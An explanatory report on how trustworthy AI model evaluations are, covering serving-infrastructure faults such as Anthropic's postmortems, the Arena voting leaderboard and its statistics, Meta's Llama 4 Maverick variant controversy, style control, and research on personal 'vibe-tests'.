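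vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how far apart the results can be. vLLM is free software that many hosts use to run models. On 4,000 prompts, Moonshot AI's service made 1,286 tool calls, all in the correct format. The first run of Kimi K2 on vLLM produced only 218 valid calls. One cause was that the software left out a marker telling the model that its turn to answer had begun. Repairs to this and other faults in how the software handled messages raised the number to 971, without any change to the weights.

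Differences between working hosts are usually smaller. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* recorded 1,958 tool calls by Kimi K2 Thinking on the company's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one and 1,703 on the host Fireworks. Chance probably explains the gap between Moonshot AI's two services, but it is a less likely explanation for the 13% shortfall at Fireworks. That shortfall doesn't prove that Fireworks gives worse answers, because a model can call tools unnecessarily. Moonshot AI also competes with the hosts it tests and uses its own service as the baseline, although others can repeat the test.

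Hosts may also compress a model to save memory and money. One method, called quantization, stores each weight less precisely, for example with 4 binary digits instead of 16. The model then needs about a quarter of the memory, but every calculation becomes slightly less exact. Careful compression often does little harm, but a short test can miss the damage when it occurs. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* therefore includes mathematics problems with very long answers, to catch faults "that short benchmarks hide".

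Length matters because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and builds on what it has already written. Suppose compression adds a 1 in 100,000 chance at each token of a mistake that ruins the answer. That mistake would ruin about 0.5% of 500-token answers, but $1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{50{,}000}$, or about 39%, of 50,000-token coding sessions, so a benchmark of short questions would barely register a fault that programmers ran into every day.

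### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The system behind a model name can also change from week to week. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes them to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the models.

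From 5 August, one fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much longer memory. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The system also tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server, so some users had a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

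On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers began to assign high probabilities to very unlikely tokens. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

A third fault appeared the same day, when Anthropic changed the code that picks each token from the most probable candidates. The change exposed a bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips, and the system sometimes left out the most probable token. The bug came and went depending on unrelated operations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It then noticed user reports about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and on 12 September it added that model to its public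 log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

Anthropic tested its systems throughout, and it gives several reasons why the tests missed what users noticed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass the task. Test results also varied a good deal by chance. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

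The tests were also unlikely to detect such a rare fault. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about four tasks in a 500-task benchmark with one request per task. Even if it turned all four from passes into failures, the score would fall by 0.8 points, well within the chance error of about 2 points. The same fault would affect 8,000 of every million customer requests. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

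Many users had suspected that Anthropic was weakening its models at busy times to save money. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders can't fully check this, but Anthropic's detailed account fits the known symptoms better than the users' suspicion does. For example, some English answers contained Thai characters, which a deliberate cut in quality would be unlikely to cause.

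### A similar episode in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 led to another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic again found three causes, including the instruction to write less. It had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers by default.

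The remaining cause resembles the problem with the ARC-AGI-3 harness. Anthropic intended Claude Code to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems users reported.

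None of the three changes altered the model's weights, and customers who used the API directly were unaffected. Users who said that "Claude" had got worse were right about the product they were using, but the underlying model had not deteriorated, and benchmark scores measured outside Claude Code were still current.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In the spring and summer of 2023, many people thought that GPT-4, then the best model in ChatGPT, was getting worse. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, denied it and suggested that people notice more faults as they use a model more. In July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou, of Stanford and UC Berkeley, seemed to prove the users right. Their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in judging whether a given number is prime had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%.

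All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% without doing any mathematics, and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They took this to mean that GPT-4 had always been bad at the task and had only switched its default answer.

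The study also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test tried to run the marks as part of the program. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this result does not measure whether the code was correct.

Chen and colleagues later revised the study to use equal numbers of primes and non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version was only guessing. But the evidence never showed that accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and results on two narrow tasks could not show that GPT-4 had got worse in general.

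Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with suitable prompting) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). A change in behaviour can be a serious problem even when capability is intact. If a company's software ran GPT-4's code automatically, that software would have broken in June even if the code was good.

### What complaints can and can't establish

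Complaints are useful for finding faults that are rare, intermittent or confined to one product, because users make far more requests than any tester and do so through the systems they pay for. They are most convincing when many people report the same specific symptom from about the same date. A symptom such as foreign characters in the middle of an English answer is much better evidence than a feeling that the model has become lazy.

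The number of complaints is weaker evidence. Suppose a model fails one task in ten, and a million people each give it five tasks a day. If the failures are independent, about 8,600 of them will see at least three failures on any given day, even though nothing has changed. If a few hundred of them post about it, the posts will look like a pattern, and other users may start to watch for mistakes they would otherwise have ignored.

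Even when something has changed, users usually can't tell what. If a model starts forgetting things, the cause might be new weights, a lower effort setting, a different system prompt or a bug in its harness, and all of these look much the same in a chat window. In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed the problem before the company understood it, but finding the cause took engineers who could see the servers, the settings and the dates of each change.

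## Leaderboards built from public votes

Arena hides the models' names until a visitor has voted, so neither a model's name nor what others say about it can influence the vote. People who complain about a model, by contrast, know its name, and many have read what others say about it. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its main text ranking, based on 9.2 million votes.

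Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on Arena with 1,527 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. No OpenAI model reached the top fifteen, although Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that GPT-6 Astra joined the ranking in September. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra had ranked above Claude Fable 5.1, which was ninth on Arena.

### From votes to scores

A visitor can pick either answer or declare a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only while the models are still anonymous.

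Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair to those that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that resembles the rating system for chess players. Its formula turns a lead of $d$ points into an expected share $P$ of the votes:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

If every visitor picks a winner, a model with a 20-point lead over another gets about 53% of the votes between them. A 100-point lead gives it about 64%, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

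Arena's software chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 above C. A then leads C by 200 points and should win about 76% of the votes between them, even if voters have never compared the two directly. This method needs far fewer votes than testing every pair, because 427 models form more than 90,000 pairs. But it assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. If C is good at exactly what A is bad at, the prediction will be wrong.

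Win percentages depend on how ties are counted. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Another version of Arena's ranking leaves ties out, and its vote counts for the leading models are about a quarter lower, so roughly one vote in four must be a tie. At that rate, a 100-point lead on the main ranking would mean about 51 wins, 25 ties and 24 losses in 100 votes. The better model would score 64% with ties split evenly, but would win 68% or 69% of the votes that weren't ties. The gap between first and tenth place is therefore wider in the version without ties, at 36 points instead of 29.

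### Margins of error and shared ranks

Arena publishes a margin of error for each score and a range of ranks that the model could plausibly hold. These were the top four in Arena's text ranking on 18 November 2026, shortly before Gemini 4 Neon joined it:

| Model | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
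| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. If Arena repeatedly collected the same number of votes, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would give. Claude Opus 5.5's interval runs from 1,501 to 1,513. Both Gemini models' intervals lie entirely above it, and seven other models' intervals overlap with it, so Claude Opus 5.5 could rank anywhere from third to tenth.

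Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious way to test for a difference. Arena treats Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon as possibly tied because their intervals just touch. But they would be tied only if Argon's true score were at the bottom of its interval and Muse Wonder's were at the top, which is unlikely. If their errors are independent, the margin of error on the 11-point difference is $\sqrt{5^2 + 6^2}$, or about 8 points, so Argon is probably ahead. The 4-point difference between Carbon and Argon could easily be chance.

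Halving a score's margin of error takes about four times as many votes. On one of Arena's narrower rankings, the leader had only 605 votes and a margin of error of 25 points. Margins also widened in July 2025, when Arena began giving more weight to pairs of models that are rarely compared. This made the ranking fairer to new and retired models but produced more shared ranks.

A real difference can still be too small to matter. Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, leads Claude Fable 5.2, in eighth, by 25 points, which means Fable should win about 46% of the votes between them. Someone who tried both models on a dozen questions would probably not notice which ranked higher.

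### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement reported a score of 1,417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That score ranked second. Testers soon noticed that the model on LMArena behaved differently from the released model.

LMArena then tested the released version, which scored about 1,273. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported its rank as 32nd. The version Meta advertised had scored 144 points higher, which implies that it would win about 70% of votes against the released version ($1/(1 + 10^{-144/400}) \approx 0.70$).

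According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta said it had been experimenting and described the variant as "optimized for conversationality". LMArena said in a statement, which Willison also quotes, that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

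Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality users saw elsewhere to services that had not yet set the models up properly. That may explain some complaints, but not the gap on LMArena, where Meta acknowledged using a different version.

The votes were sound, since visitors preferred the experimental version's answers, but Meta was wrong to use them to promote another model. Meta labeled the tested version "experimental", but few readers would have guessed from that word that the model they were about to download would rank thirty places lower.

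The released Maverick's 32nd place didn't prove that it was a bad model either. The Decoder pointed out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time, and that many of the gaps between models were tiny. By November 2026, Maverick had dropped to 260th, but its score had risen to about 1,327. Arena had changed its calculations by then, and the scale has no natural zero, so scores are comparable only within the same table on the same day.

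### Private variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta tested. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million votes with a sample of comparisons they collected from the site in early 2025. They found 27 unreleased Meta variants and 10 from Google under code names on the main text arena. Meta had 43 across the text and image arenas combined.

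LMArena privately told each company how its variants had scored and published a score only if the company released the model. A company could therefore test many variants, release the one with the highest score and never reveal the others. This is selective reporting, as when a developer publishes only its best benchmark results, but here the scores came from public votes.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show Cohere's model less often than its rivals'. They disclose this, and several co-authors came from universities and a non-profit institute, but Cohere stood to gain from a change in the rules.

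Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they used a simulation to estimate the gain from testing several variants. Their summary puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, but their detailed account puts it at about 50 points for twenty. These figures can't both follow from the same assumptions, because testing twenty variants should help more than testing ten.

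The gain depends on how widely the variants' scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty averages 1.87. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from twenty requires about 27. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, objected that the simulated gain came entirely from the assumed spread. That objection is right, and neither number measures how much Meta actually gained.

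### Luck and real differences between variants

Variants of a model can score differently because they differ in quality or because of chance in the votes. If a company submits the same model ten times, the scores will differ only by chance, and the highest will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average. A standard error is about half the published margin. With 4,000 votes, the margin is roughly 10 points, so the highest score would be about 8 points too high, equivalent to one extra win in a hundred votes. With 1,000 votes, the fewest that Arena accepts, it would be about 15 points too high.

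LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain at 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This fits the same reasoning, since the best of 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, and the standard error with that many votes is a little over 5 points. LMArena also stressed that the gain fades as new votes arrive. If the top-scoring variant collects as many votes after its release as before, about half of the gain will disappear.

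Suppose instead that a company tests ten variants whose true scores differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each measurement has a standard error of 5. The variant with the highest measured score will appear to be about 32 points above the average variant. Of that lead, 94% ($20^2/(20^2 + 5^2)$) reflects a real advantage with Arena's voters, and new votes would remove only the other 2 points.

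Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's small models without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the scores' margins of error, about 20 points each, overlapped. Chance easily explains the 17-point gap, but a company that published only the higher score would still have moved up four places.

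The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point difference is a little more than chance would usually produce, so part of it is probably real. Cohere could not have known from its internal tests which version voters would prefer.

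LMArena defended this use of the site by saying, "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." If a company releases the same version that won, its customers get a model that Arena's visitors prefer. But the model may be better only in the ways those visitors reward, and the practice is unfair to rivals that test only once. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger competitor just by choosing among more versions.

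The two sides also disagree about whether every company had the same access to private testing. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy and found no academic laboratory that used it. LMArena answered that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. A published rule can still favour large companies, because they have more variants to test and more staff who know the rule.

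### Unequal access to visitors' prompts

The companies whose models are compared also see what the visitor asked. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from these comparisons and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka.

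LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the comparisons, not the 8.8% it said the study had reported. The difference is mostly due to definitions. Singh and colleagues count 8.9% for fully open-source models, which disclose more than their weights, and list open-weight models separately. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, and said it did this to give visitors a better experience.

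To test whether such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of training data from Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra data brought no general improvement.

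An automated judge (an AI model that grades other models' answers) decided those comparisons. LMArena therefore rejected the experiment as evidence about its own ranking, which uses human votes. The experiment makes it plausible that a company can tune a model to Arena's prompts, but it doesn't show how many points that would add. Repeated prompts might also help, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

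Another complaint was about retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score is based on the questions people asked while it was active, and those questions change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model with excellent Russian might have gained from this, but only if it still appeared in comparisons.

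### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the study's recommendations. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises to publish a list of all retired models. If a company tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This deals with the part of a high score that is due to luck. LMArena had first proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes, and only for companies that tested more than ten variants at once. The current rule applies to every model tested anonymously and later released, but it doesn't specify how many new votes are needed.

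The rules also address what happened with Maverick. A company that wants a published score shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it.

Companies may still test several variants in private, with no fixed limit on the number. Arena shares the results only with the company, which may withdraw a variant before the test ends. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit companies to perhaps three variants at a time and to publish every score permanently. If a model is already public, nobody can stop its test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the result.

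Arena also still gives companies conversation data from tests of their unreleased models. It earns its income by selling evaluations to businesses, including the developers whose models it ranks. This doesn't show that it favours anyone. Because Arena publishes its ranking software and some of the votes, outsiders can check the calculation, but not the scores of variants that companies never released.

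### Length, formatting and style control

Even with honest testing, voters may reward an answer for how it looks. *Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of how people and AI models judge text, found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Rating qualities such as accuracy separately helped the AI judges considerably but made no significant difference with crowd workers. People may not know, or may not check, whether a fluent answer is true.

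In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, of the team that runs the leaderboard, asked why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, when many users' experience suggested otherwise. When they corrected the scores for the length of the answers and for Markdown (the marks that produce headings, lists and bold text), the order of the models changed.

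This correction, called style control, adds terms for answer length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. For each comparison, the software records how much longer and more heavily formatted one answer was than the other. It then uses all the votes to estimate how many points such differences are usually worth. If model A leads model B by 40 points, but A's answers are typically twice as long and that much extra length is usually worth 30 points, A's corrected lead would be 10 points.

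Arena's main text ranking now includes style control. Arena still publishes a ranking without it, and the two can differ considerably. Meta's Muse Wonder was seventh in a version without style control from autumn 2026 and third in the style-controlled ranking of 18 November. The rankings are from different dates, so newer votes may account for some of the difference.

Style control had the opposite effect on the experimental Maverick, but lowered it only from second to fifth place. Either its answers had other merits, or the correction missed part of its appeal. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) later extended the method to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds, but they warn that their analysis is observational. If friendly answers also tend to be better, correcting for friendliness may remove some credit for real quality.

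The same problem affects length. A long answer may contain padding or cover a case that the short one missed, just as a table may be decoration or the clearest way to compare five phones. Style control applies an average over all votes, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases in a particular answer. The right correction also varies with the task. When Arena found that style had a different effect on answers based on web searches, it went back to uncorrected scores for that ranking.

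Companies can exploit such tastes without intending to deceive anyone. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to give a reward model a strong preference for certain formats. A reward model is a program that scores answers during training so that the chatbot learns to write what people like. A company that trains on visitors' votes could therefore unintentionally produce a chatbot that overuses bullet points.

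Arena has used the same statistical technique to correct two other biases. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats, in which the visitor has chosen a model, into anonymous comparisons. Voters in these comparisons tended to favour the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. The names were hidden, so the most likely reason for the second bias is that a similar model continued the conversation more smoothly.

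### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues found that removing only two particular votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes would have changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another.

In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. In the Bradley–Terry calculation, a vote affects a score roughly in proportion to how unexpected it is. A loss has a weight of 0.5 if the model had a 50% chance of winning, and 0.95 if it had a 95% chance. A careless vote can therefore lower a strong model's score almost twice as much when its opponent is weak as when the two are evenly matched.

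| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

These are worst cases, because Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Deleting two votes at random would almost never have mattered. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. The basketball figure supports this reading, because nobody doubts who won those games, yet removing 17 of them would change the top team.

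MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges may be the reason. But it compared only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make its rankings more stable.

Dishonest votes are a more serious concern than careless ones. Huang and colleagues cite research in which adding a few hundred manipulated votes to about 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. In another study they cite, replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Since 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also discards conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its name (less than 4% of votes) and limits how often the same popular prompt can count. These filters make manipulation harder, but outsiders can't tell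 how much of it the filters catch.

The leading models' scores are so close that even a small effect from either problem can change their order. Moving a model by 100 points would take far more votes, so a large gap on Arena is much safer evidence than which model ranks first.

### What people ask, and who votes

Public votes can cover requests that no script can grade. A visitor who asks for a condolence letter, or an explanation a child would understand, will notice if the reply is patronising or misses the point. Arena applies the same method to web pages, where much of the quality is visual.

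Another strength is the supply of new questions, which limits contamination. Most prompts on Arena in a given month are new, and even if a model was trained on an old prompt, its training data can't show which answer the next visitor will prefer.

Visitors judge an answer soon after reading it. They may vote before they have run the code, followed the medical advice or found a gap in the contract. Long tasks are also harder to vote on than short ones. At the time of Singh and colleagues' study, prompts were limited to 12,000 characters, perhaps 2,000 words, which ruled out many reports and most software projects. Since June 2026, Arena has had a separate ranking for agents, which also uses behavioural signs of success or failure, such as whether people download the files an agent has made.

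Anyone can vote, and Arena describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. But they chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, so they are hardly typical of people who use AI at work. Singh and colleagues believe that developers are overrepresented among them, and mention a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

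When Arena introduced a ranking for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all its prompts qualified. Arena found that these prompts separated the models more sharply. It also publishes rankings for eight occupational fields, including law, medicine and software. A lawyer would probably learn more from the legal ranking than from the overall one, though the legal ranking has wider margins of error because it is based on fewer votes.

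The overall score also averages over people who may want opposite things. Suppose 60% of visitors always prefer model A's chatty answers, and the other 40% always prefer model B's brief ones. A will lead by about 70 points, and more votes will only make that lead more certain, even though four out of ten visitors would be better off with B.

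## Tests that individual users run for themselves

People who test models themselves avoid this averaging because they ask their own questions and judge the answers by their own needs. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people run these "vibe-tests" and then tried to imitate them in a controlled experiment.

### What people do when they vibe-test

The researchers surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through sites such as X and Reddit, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Nearly three quarters typically try tasks from their own work, about two thirds compare answers from different models, and 45% give deliberately vague instructions to see how a model responds. When judging answers, 92% consider correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fits their way of working.

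Of those who answered the question, 86% had used a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. But a single such experience is enough for a "yes", and anyone who tries a lot of models has probably had one. The survey also asked how closely people's impressions match published results, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half chose 5 or 6, and only 23% chose 2 or 3. Most of these users seem to find benchmarks a fair but sometimes misleading guide.

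The survey respondents weren't typical users. Nearly all were AI experts or had another technical background, and 92% used AI every day. People who enjoy testing models are also probably more willing to fill in a survey about it.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube videos, 10 Reddit threads, and 10 blog posts and news articles. They used AI models to pick out the individual tests, checked the results, and drew up two lists from this material and the survey.

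The first list has seven "input dimensions", the ways people vary a test. For example, they choose the kind of task and its difficulty, and whether to set it in a real situation, name an audience, supply some code or leave part of the request unsaid. The second has eleven "output dimensions", the ways people compare and judge answers. These include correctness, tone, the mental effort an answer takes to follow, whether the result can go straight into the user's work, how readily the model follows instructions, and whether it does equally well on a second run.

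The researchers accepted only reports that described a concrete test and gave a personal judgement, so the collection shows what vibe-tests look like but not how common each kind is.

### The same exercise for a beginner and an expert

For the experiment, Itzhak and colleagues took 100 short Python exercises from each of two benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+. One exercise is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit.

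They invented four users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each had a written profile that weighted different qualities of an answer from 1 to 5. In the beginner's profile, clarity and a human-like manner both have a weight of 5. In the developer's profile, a human-like manner has a weight of 1, and only fit with existing work has a weight of 5.

GPT-5.1 then rewrote every exercise in each user's voice, without changing what the program had to do. In the beginner's version of the bit exercise, a statistics student asks for simple code, a short explanation before each block, and a few small experiments to try afterwards. In the developer's version, the user asks for only the finished function and a very brief note on the idea behind it and its efficiency.

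Any rewording might change the result, so the researchers also made neutral paraphrases as controls. These could add a phrase like "Perform the following task:" but contained no information about the user.

Two models answered each version, and the benchmark's own tests checked their programs. If only one model's program passed, that model won. Otherwise, AI judges compared the two answers on seven qualities from the user's point of view, and their verdicts, weighted according to the profile, determined the overall winner. The judges saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, because an automated judge may favour the answer in a particular position.

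These are GPT-5.1's win rates on MBPP+ against GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from the same company:

| User | Original prompts | Neutral paraphrases | Personalised prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

By default, GPT-5.1 tended to give little more than the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained everything like a tutor. The original exercises don't specify who is asking, so the judges, rating on a beginner's behalf, were marking GPT-5.1 down for leaving out explanations that hadn't been requested. When the prompt included a request for explanations, GPT-5.1 usually won. The developer asked both models in the prompt to be brief, which probably removed much of GPT-5.1's earlier advantage.

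The 3% therefore reflects GPT-5.1's default style more than its ability to help a beginner. A user who rejects a model for terse answers might do better to ask it for longer ones before switching.

Correctness had little to do with the result, and pass rates would have shown the two models as nearly equal. When the researchers counted every exercise that both models solved as a tie, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose only from 2% to 10%. Itzhak and colleagues correctly stress that the effect extends beyond those exercises, but those exercises account for about 66 points of the 74-point rise.

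Longer prompts don't fully explain the effect either. Adding one to three words, as in "Write a simple function", raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner from 3% to 16%.

The effect was weaker for some pairs of models. For the beginner, Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 48% to 93% against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, but Qwen3-32B stayed at 54% against the smaller Qwen3-14B.

### How much the 77% can bear

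GPT-5.1 wrote the personalised prompts, competed, and was one of the three judges. GPT-OSS-20B was also a judge. In a second version, Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge. In that version, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose only to 40%, still ten times its rate on the original prompts, but GPT-OSS-20B remained the winner.

The researchers also recalculated the main results using only the judge that wasn't competing, Qwen3-14B. The beginner's figure barely changed, at 72%, but the advanced developer's fell from 58% to 40%, which changes the winner. The beginner's shift towards GPT-5.1 seems reliable, but its size depends a lot on who writes the prompts and who judges.

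No beginner took part. Six graduate students checked the AI judges by comparing answers from two of the other pairs of models, again from an imagined user's point of view. On the original prompts, they agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the AI judges 89%, although the researchers had chosen comparisons on which at least two AI judges agreed. On personalised prompts, the students agreed with each other only 40% of the time and with the AI judges 50%, which is no better than chance after accounting for their overall voting habits.

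That second result is based on only eight comparisons. The students described the work as exhausting, admitted to skimming long answers, and found it hard to judge on behalf of someone whose needs they didn't share. Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive and accept that the AI judges could still be biased, even though the task was difficult. The 77% is therefore the AI models' estimate of what a beginner would choose.

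A further check used profiles built from a real beginner's public Reddit posts and from the programming YouTube channel Fireship. GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 4% to 68% for the beginner and from 28% to 53% for Fireship. This check used only 25 exercises, and AI judges again stood in for the people.

The experiment also used small exercises with one answer each, a very different test from a programmer spending an afternoon correcting a model and having it try again.

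### The pelican on a bicycle

In the survey, 39% of users typically use a few test prompts of their own, and 18% have a "golden prompt" that they always use to judge a new model quickly. The best-known golden prompt is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", from the software developer and blogger Simon Willison.

SVG is an image format in which written code describes each shape, so a model that produces only text can still draw. To draw a pelican on a bicycle, the model has to work out where the wheels, frame, beak and legs belong and write their positions as coordinates. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) says he chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was nearly certain that no such drawings existed yet for models to train on.

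The test is appealing because a drawing usually takes a few minutes at most and costs less than a dollar, and readers need no expertise to see when a bicycle has no pedals. The prompt has stayed the same, so they can also compare a new model's pelican with those from the previous two years. By late November 2026, Willison had published 163 posts with the pelican tag.

Some of those posts show how reasoning effort affects the drawings. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain pelican for 4 cents at the "high" setting. At "xhigh", the drawing cost 24 cents, and Willison considered it competitive with those of the more expensive Gemini 4 Neon. Model families also have recognisable drawing styles, and Willison has used the pelican test to guess which company made an unnamed preview model.

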